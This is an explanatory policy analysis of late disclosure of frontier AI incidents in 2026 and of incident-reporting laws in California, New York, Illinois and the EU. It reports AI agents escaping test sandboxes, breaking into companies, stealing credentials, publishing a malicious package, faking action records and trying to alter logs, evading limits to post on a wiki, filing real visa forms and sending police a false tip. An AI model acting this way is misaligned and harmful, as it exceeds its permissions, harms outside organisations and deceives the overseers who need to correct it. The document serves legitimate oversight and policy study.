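*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic kept the "very low" rating in February 2026. On 14 August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same report covered Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic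 was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

The higher rating was an unusual admission, but no new test result prompted it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had overlooked the contractor platforms where its biological safeguards were off. The company now rates the risk its models posed then as low instead of very low.

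Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the model's criticisms. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. This is a rare case in which outsiders know that a company omitted something specific. The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating.

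A company can also make a result look better by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in the report that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it makes the August assessment harder to compare with earlier ones.

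The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. He also questioned whether Anthropic should be reassured by its monitoring, since it had not noticed its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The research organisation GovAI also welcomed the reports in its analysis of the policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

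Outside review could help. METR reviewed part of the February report, including five passages missing from the public version, and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a defined degree. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also request one, but had not done so for the August report.

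### Signs of a backlog

The August report comes closest to a sudden release of accumulated findings. Besides the safeguard lapse, it disclosed that contractors had obtained a key to restricted models, which Anthropic had confirmed after an outside tip in April. Zvi's summary lists several more problems, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

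But the timing fits a regular schedule better than Jin and Myers's model, in which managers stop hiding bad news when doing so becomes too costly. Anthropic had committed to publish within six months of its February report, and it did. A regular schedule still releases findings of different ages together, so the older ones wait longer. But it limits the backlog, as long as the company includes everything it knows in each report.

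Each of the late cards of 2025 covered a single model, and Google published its results in stages over three months, so these cards don't look like a backlog either. Nothing public indicates that Google, OpenAI or xAI saved up bad test results from several models and released them together. Detecting such a backlog would require the dates of every test and every card.

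## What follows when the news comes out late

Much of what follows when a finding comes out late would have happened without the delay, though people tend to blame the delay for all of it. The harm from the delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the company had published as soon as it reasonably could.

Two OpenAI cases from 2026 show the difference between the consequences of an incident and those of disclosing it late. The company announced its part in the Hugging Face breach two days after discovering it, so there was almost no delay in disclosure. Buie-Moltz reports that two members of Congress nevertheless cited the breach within days, in a bill to give federal officials emergency powers over certain AI systems. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had promised "decisive action". These were consequences of the breach itself and of OpenAI's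 failure to notice it sooner. The German wiki is closer to the opposite case. The site's operator spent some hours cleaning up the agents' posts, and much of the anger in September was about OpenAI's silence. The comparison is rough, because the wiki story reached people who already distrusted the company after the Hugging Face breach.

### Other developers

Anthropic's review in July is the best evidence that a warning helps other developers. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three break-ins within another day or so, which suggests that it would have searched sooner if the warning had come sooner.

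By about 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet. If the company had published a short notice on 9 June, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, a rough estimate is that Anthropic would have found the April break-ins by 12 June. It would have told the affected organisations on 15 June instead of 27 July, 42 days earlier. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, so an earlier review could also have prevented any later break-ins.

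This estimate probably overstates the benefit of early warnings. Anthropic might have ignored a notice in June about agents getting onto the internet, because it would have been less alarming than news of a break-in at a well-known company.

Even the July warning had a narrow effect. Anthropic searched for the kind of failure OpenAI had described and continued its other tests. In one of those tests, Hoefer writes, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, so some came after Anthropic had begun its review. The department processed none of them.

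The detail in a disclosure therefore matters as well as its speed. Other developers learned from OpenAI's first announcement that a model could escape from a test. The reports in late August contained more that they could use. According to Casar's summary of those reports in his September letter, about 1,200 agents coordinated on the internal message board, some 700 of them took part in the attack, and investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter logs. A developer that knows this has reason not to rely on logs that its agents can edit.

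In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Monitors built after an incident are likely to do better on that incident than on an unfamiliar one. But other developers can't run even this test until someone tells them what to look for.

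The most consequential missed warning may have been about Anthropic's January break-in, which SecurityWeek reports involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed the break-in at the time, Irregular could have checked its other tests before Anthropic's models broke out again in April and Google's did in May. By Anthropic's account, the break-in was not detected at the time, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have helped.

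### People and organisations affected

The best-known complaint came from Philadelphia's police, who called a two-month delay in disclosing a false murder tip "unacceptable". The tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

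The delay did the police very little harm because, by luck, the tip went to a spam folder and nobody investigated it. If it had reached a detective, the police could have spent up to 81 days looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last week or two of that time, so faster disclosure alone would have removed only a small part of the risk.

Anthropic reports that in the most serious break-in, its model took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it stole there to get further into the company's network.

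Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, so they had no particular reason to replace their credentials or close the security gaps. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and other intruders could have done the same. If the chance of another intruder getting in were 2% a month, it would add up to between 6% and 8% over the three to four months between an April break-in and Anthropic's notice. The three days Anthropic took to tell the organisations after finding the incidents would account for about 0.2 percentage points of that.

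Notifying the known victims does not inform everyone who may need to know. Anthropic notified three organisations and the registry that had hosted the package, but the package had also run on other systems, and some of their owners may have learned about it only from the published account.

On the German wiki, the moderator could see the damage but probably did not know whom to ask to stop it. Nolan reports that when moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround that pointed the others to a backup page. A message from OpenAI in late June would have come too late to prevent most of the cleanup work, since the agents stopped at about the time the company apparently found them. It would have been more useful to the operators of the other sites, who may not have known there was anything to look for.

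### Letters, subpoenas and demands for testimony

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI | Keep all relevant records, including those of earlier incidents, and stop tests of advanced hacking until it can run them safely |
| 3 August | Two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | OpenAI | A briefing |
| 10 August | 29 representatives | OpenAI | The logs, and answers to 23 questions |
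| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | OpenAI | A list of all incidents, and the reasons for not disclosing the use of public websites |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents |
| 26 October | Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic executives, and individuals at other companies | Testimony |
| 29 October | 20 House Democrats | OpenAI | A promise not to fire staff who share safety information |

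The early requests were mostly about the breach. In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), a Republican and a Democrat asked how the models had got around their safeguards and why nobody had identified the activity sooner.

The 29 representatives went further, asking OpenAI in a letter from Representative Casar's office about similar cases and how many of its internal models' unauthorised actions it had disclosed. A full answer would have shown roughly how much OpenAI had withheld.

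Neither leading company provided that number. Casar had put a similar question to Anthropic, and he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that its reply did not address it. Anthropic had been fairly quick to publish the incidents it found that summer, but a company can disclose particular incidents promptly and still not say how many others there were.

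The representatives had also asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it of such an incident. According to Constantin, the October letter cites a New York Times report that two employees told executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly defended the pace of testing by pointing to the models' release schedule. The representatives complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

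After the wiki story, the Office of Senator Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites, why it had not disclosed this, and when it had told the board committee responsible for safety. The delay led fairly directly to these questions, because OpenAI would have faced few of them if it had announced the incident in June.

Letters from individual members of Congress do not compel an answer, but demands from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, carry legal force. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the October subpoenas, which are part of an inquiry the agency began in the summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers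 security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency plans to send demands to other organisations later. OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff could use marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what its employees knew on the same date. Disclosure dates could then become evidence of deception. This is only an inference from the list of documents, since the FTC has not said it is investigating delay.

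Prompt publication did not obviously protect Anthropic. It published its first three break-ins six days after finding them, yet it is the only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed it wants to question. The FTC sent the demands on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, connects the demands with the company's warning that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Politics may therefore explain the demands more than the disclosures do.

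If other developers conclude that disclosing a problem brings the same subpoenas as staying silent, they have less reason to disclose. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, thought the worst outcome would be companies hiding faults for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Anthropic said that the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But one company's experience over a few months is weak evidence that this fear is changing anyone's behaviour.

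### Trust inside and outside the company

Late disclosure can leave staff knowing much more than the public. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that the breach looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. An employee in that position has to decide whether to keep quiet or talk to someone.

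In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to the lawmakers' letter, the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research, one of the groups that had reviewed the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI, the three had mishandled sensitive information, and their safety concerns played no part in the decision. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

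Delayed disclosure did not necessarily cause this dispute, and it isn't clear who is right. Either way, other employees may become more cautious about talking to outsiders, which could further delay the disclosure of findings that only staff know about.

Late disclosure also seems to make outsiders less willing to accept a company's later assurances. After the wiki story, experts returned to the terms OpenAI had set for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that those terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, added that reviewers who depend on a developer for access have to weigh how hard they can push. Both would probably have objected to those terms anyway, but the wiki story gave outsiders a concrete reason to ask what fell outside the review's scope.

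The effect on the wider public is harder to judge. Polls can show that people distrust AI companies, but without questions specifically about late disclosure, they cannot separate distrust caused by the delay from distrust caused by the incidents themselves.

### Valuations, customers and share prices

No published estimate appears to exist of how late disclosure has affected an AI developer's valuation or customer numbers, or the share price of a listed parent or partner. OpenAI and Anthropic had no daily share price when their incidents came out. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra the day before the wiki story, so any change in its sales that month could have come from the new model.

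The shares of listed backers, such as Microsoft for OpenAI or Amazon and Alphabet for Anthropic, are also a poor instrument. Suppose a backer worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion, and late disclosure lowers the developer's value by 2%. The backer loses $4 billion, or 0.13% of its own value. If its shares typically move by 1.2% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, a researcher who wanted the average fall to be twice its standard error would need

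n = (2 × 1.2 ÷ 0.133)² ≈ 325 similar disclosures.

There have been about ten. A steady share price would therefore be compatible with no effect and with a loss of billions of dollars.

The cyberattack study by Amir and colleagues is still the closest substitute for direct evidence, although it could not clearly separate the effect of concealing an attack from the effect of the attack being more severe. Researchers will have a better chance of measuring the effect of concealment once Anthropic's shares trade daily.

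### The case against very early disclosure

Faster publication could do harm by causing alarm, dulling attention or helping attackers. The cases of 2026 offer some evidence on each of these.

The attorneys general's reaction shows how alarm could backfire. They demanded that OpenAI stop its internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Developers use such tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, so a long halt could leave them knowing less about its dangers. Short pauses are easier to defend. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after its three break-ins, and briefly stopped its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

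But most of this alarm was a reaction to the events, and a later announcement would have caused it too. Publishing early adds alarm only when the findings turn out to be wrong or unimportant.

The worry about attention is stronger in theory. Suppose developers publish 100 findings a month, two of them serious, and an official has time to read 20 carefully. If nothing marks the serious ones, the official has about a 4% chance of reading both. Developers could largely solve this by grading each finding's severity. Small reports can also be useful in bulk, even if nobody reads each one closely. Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can reveal which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

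By October, after about two months of disclosures, there was little sign of fatigue. National media still covered a tip to police that had gone unread, in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), as did local television, in Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). Fatigue might set in if reports arrived every day.

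A report can help attackers if it describes a flaw that others have not yet repaired. Anthropic's July post described the break-ins in some detail, but Anthropic reduced this risk by withholding the victims' names and most of the transcripts. Anthropic published the post before it had managed to reach the third organisation, so naming that organisation would have told attackers about a weak target before its owners knew.

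How sure a company should be before it discloses a problem depends on whom it tells. Suppose the engineer at Larch, the invented developer, thinks on the day she finds the emails that there is a 30% chance they reached the supplier. Checking would cost the supplier $5,000, and a warning would save it $100,000 if they had. The warning would therefore save $30,000 on average, more than the cost of checking, so Larch should call the supplier that day. It should call if the chance is anything above 5%. If Larch instead announced its suspicion to 1,000 customers and each spent $5,000 on checks, the checks would cost $5 million to protect one supplier.

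This is a reason to confirm a finding before publishing it widely, but it gives a company little excuse to delay telling the affected party. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in the cases it disclosed in October, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). But the week or two it took to tell the Philadelphia police is hard to justify, because calling one department would have taken almost no effort.

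## Laws and voluntary rules on reporting AI incidents to governments and the public

The law can require a developer to report an incident to a government without requiring it to tell the public. California and the European Union had imposed such reporting duties by the summer of 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois add more from 1 January 2027. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from developers, hacked companies, outside researchers and government testers, not through any reporting law.

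The rules differ in what triggers a report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, what the report must contain and who sees it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
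| Clock starts | Discovery | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Content | Four short items | Four short items | Four short items | An initial account, then updates and a final report |
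| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and national authorities |
| Later summary | Anonymised, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised, yearly from 2028 | Anonymised, yearly from 2029 | None required |

### Which companies must report

California's law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have extra duties. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. So does the Illinois law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

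Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but New York's attorney general can seek penalties for a missed report only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

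New York and Illinois are still preparing to carry out their laws. New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. So California's was the only one of the three state laws in force during that summer's incidents.

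In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" in days, and OpenAI has signed the entire code.

### What triggers a report

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. It is any one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and death or injury results.
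- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

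The bar is so high that these laws would not require a developer to report the theft of its best model's weights if nobody was hurt. A crash in the developer's share price would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold. New York's Act says that lost equity value is not property damage, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the same exclusion.

The definition of a reportable incident has no category for safeguard failures. Anthropic's biological safeguards were off on contractor platforms for 11 months, and this would not have required a report unless a disaster had followed. The false murder tip to Philadelphia's police would not have qualified either.

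Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the definition depends on judgments nobody can make without information that a report is supposed to provide, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater catastrophic risk. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

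The main argument for a narrow trigger is that a wide one could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to track the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Arnold and Llerena reply that a report of only a few lines takes little effort, so states can ask for many. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Their reply addresses the burden on companies better than the burden on officials, who would still have to decide which reports to follow up.

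The EU code covers more incidents than the US state laws, including serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment that falls far short of a catastrophe. But the EU's rules also leave out many near misses, and GovAI recommends that both the EU and the US states add them.

### Test results have separate rules

California and New York require large developers to publish some test results, even though an alarming result does not count as a critical safety incident. Developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card that contains this information is enough. Illinois has a similar rule.

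The laws help settle the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as a preview weeks before it published a model card. Under California's law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The only exception is access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview open to the general public would probably count as deployment, although a company could argue that it released the preview to collect feedback.

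Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Under this wording, a company that carries out no assessment has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

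Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This is close to the rule in Grossman's market for boxes of apples, where a seller may stay silent but may not lie. The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so a misleading account of a smaller incident would be illegal only if it broke another law.

### When the clock starts

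California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. A developer could read this as 15 days from when its staff decide that an event meets the definition, which would give it a reason to delay that decision. General Motors had to report a safety defect within five days of determining that it existed, but took years to make that determination.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is harder to evade. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company can therefore miss the deadline before it decides whether an incident has occurred. A lawyer might argue that the "or" lets the company choose the later date, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. Illinois has only the reasonable-belief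 test, according to Morrison Foerster.

EU reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from the day the company becomes aware. According to The Next Web, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

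When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. On 14 April, an engineer found the emails that Larch's model had sent to a supplier, and on 20 April the safety team classed the case as an incident. If the emails had qualified as an incident under every rule, a deadline counted from the classification would have ended six days later than one of the same length counted from the discovery.

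| Rule | Report due, counting from the engineer's find | Report due, counting from the safety team's decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 17 April | 23 April |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 19 April | 25 April |
| California, 15 days | 29 April | 5 May |

Larch published on 2 June, so an authority would have known between four and seven weeks before the public did.

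California's and New York's definitions also don't explain when a company, as opposed to one of its engineers, has discovered or learned something. At OpenAI, one team had noticed agents leaving messages on an internal server by late May, but the people in charge of the July response apparently did not know. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a reporting deadline could have passed before any senior manager had heard of the problem. That seems harsh, but counting only what managers know would give companies a reason to keep them uninformed.

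None of these reporting deadlines starts before the company detects the incident. Anthropic did not find its model's January break-in until August, so even a one-hour deadline would have allowed that seven-month delay.

### What a report contains

The state laws require a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report on the Hugging Face breach could meet these requirements in four sentences: "The breach began on 11 July. It qualifies because the models deceived their developer and evaded its controls. Agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. The developer was using the models internally."

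The list does not include the date of discovery, so the company does not have to report it. An official who received this report would know when the incident happened and when the report arrived, but not how long the company took to discover the incident. The official also could not tell from the report whether the company had met the deadline, which runs from the date of discovery.

Arnold and Llerena list other things a reader of such a report would want to know, including:

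- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
- Had the developer seen similar incidents before?
- How long did it take to detect and stop the activity?
- How soon did the developer tell the affected parties?
- Is any of the harm still going on?

California and New York allow a developer to amend its report if it learns more after filing, but don't require it to. Under the EU code, the first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Required updates suit AI incidents better, since the first explanation is often wrong. Anthropic, for example, published an explanation of why its models had broken into three companies and withdrew it about six weeks later.

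Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), New York's new office can consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including for information from after an incident. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California's law works for years. They say the state will have to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

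### Who sees a report

Companies send incident reports to a government authority, and the reports mostly stay there. California and New York exempt them from their public-records laws, so journalists cannot get them through records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. In Illinois, the attorney general, who enforces the law, receives each report directly.

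The public gets at most a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029. If a developer reports an incident to both states in mid-January 2027, the public might wait one year for an anonymous mention in New York's summary and two years for one in Illinois's.

Incident reports will also be difficult to anonymize without losing useful detail, because there are so few frontier developers. "An agent escaped from a hacking test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models" would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. If the office removes enough detail to prevent that, other developers may learn little from the rest.

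Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more openly, because competitors and people who might sue them can't read the reports. It also keeps back details of unrepaired flaws that could help attackers. But Arnold and Llerena argue that a government gains little from a report that stays with a state agency with limited powers. They find it especially odd that some states restrict the sharing of assessments of internal models, which are probably the most useful documents for national security. They also point out that outside experts asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach, which they could do only because the breach was public.

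Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. US officials might therefore learn about an incident at an American company from the Commission.

Members of the public can also submit reports. In California and New York, the authorities must review reports from developers and may review those from anyone else. The moderator of the German wiki or the researchers who traced the agents there could have used such a channel if they had known whose agents these were and could have argued that the case met the definition.

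### The federal government

Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that US law imposed no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it had not yet caused concrete harm, so a developer that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

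Older laws that were not written for AI cover some AI incidents. Every state requires companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. After a break-in by an AI agent, this duty would usually fall first on the company that held the data, even though the agent's developer might know much more about what the agent took. Listed companies also have duties to investors.

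In October 2026, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. The federal agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA offered voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instruction. This definition covers far more than the state laws do because the agent doesn't have to hurt or deceive anyone, so it includes many near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment and is stopped before it reaches another company.

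The agencies' practices also cover notifying affected parties, whereas California's reporting rule does not require a developer to contact the people whose systems its model broke into.

States can give voluntary federal guidance legal force. California's law allows its Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks state law if it doesn't. New York has the same arrangement but also requires a copy of each report. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will accept only a federal system that includes independent audits.

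### OpenAI's own procedure

OpenAI's reporting scheme of September 2026 differs in purpose from the laws because it leads to publication. Its trigger is also much wider, since an employee need only suspect a case of misalignment. Fried and Sabin report that the company says it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Under the state laws, such uncertainty is a reason not to report.

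Reviewers place each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit |

The first two deadlines are short compared with the disclosure lags recorded in 2026, such as the roughly ten weeks for OpenAI's message board. But they do little to speed up disclosure unless the count starts soon after an employee raises the case. If it starts when reviewers assign a track, a case could wait in the queue for a month and still be disclosed "within six business days".

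The last track is mostly for complex cases involving third parties, so it would probably cover Larch's emails to its supplier and any incident like the German wiki. The case that led OpenAI to promise the scheme might therefore have had no deadline under it. OpenAI could solve most of this problem by routinely publishing the initial notices that the scheme allows.

Staff can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to disclose, but no outsider hears these appeals. The company can change or abandon the scheme at any time, and no authority can fine it for missing a deadline. The company has said it wants to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria.

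A single incident would trigger Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model only if the incident changed the company's view of how dangerous the model is.

### The Hugging Face breach under the rules

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. That rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under California law. OpenAI had to report the breach there only if it met every part of the fourth definition.

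| Part of the definition | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Arguably in July, and more likely on later evidence | Doubtful |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Yes, if the techniques were deceptive | The agents got around a limit, but not clearly by deception |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably | Probably |
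| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unlikely |

Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, when little was known. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because the models got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The late-August reports of agents faking records and trying to alter logs make deception more likely.

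The breach happened during a test, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that this excludes it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company or tried to provoke one.

They consider the last part the hardest to meet. Being able to hack without human direction makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in ability, and a break-in with limited financial damage is much less serious than mass injury. A reasonable counterargument is that the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The harm was too small to meet the definition, but the law requires evidence of increased risk, not an actual catastrophe.

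A definition with several uncertain parts is hard to satisfy even if each part is fairly likely. Suppose a lawyer put the chance of meeting the deception, test and risk parts at 70%, 80% and 30%, and treated them as independent. The chance of meeting all three would be

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 17%.

GovAI reports that California officials reached the same practical conclusion, saying the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts there, unless New York's office used its rule-making power to ask for more.

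The EU code fits the breach much better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's security staff found the suspicious activity on 19 July, so the report would have been due by 24 July. GovAI says that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The breach was a control incident under the federal agencies' definition, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and no one had told them to attack Hugging Face.

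### The German wiki under the rules

California's law almost certainly did not cover the wiki incident. The agents' posts created some hours of work for the site's operator but caused no death, injury or large-scale damage. The agents did evade a restriction by writing on the web when OpenAI had let them only read it, but the fourth category covers this only if the model also deceives its developer. Posting thousands of messages on a public site is unlikely to count as deception, although OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the messages for some weeks.

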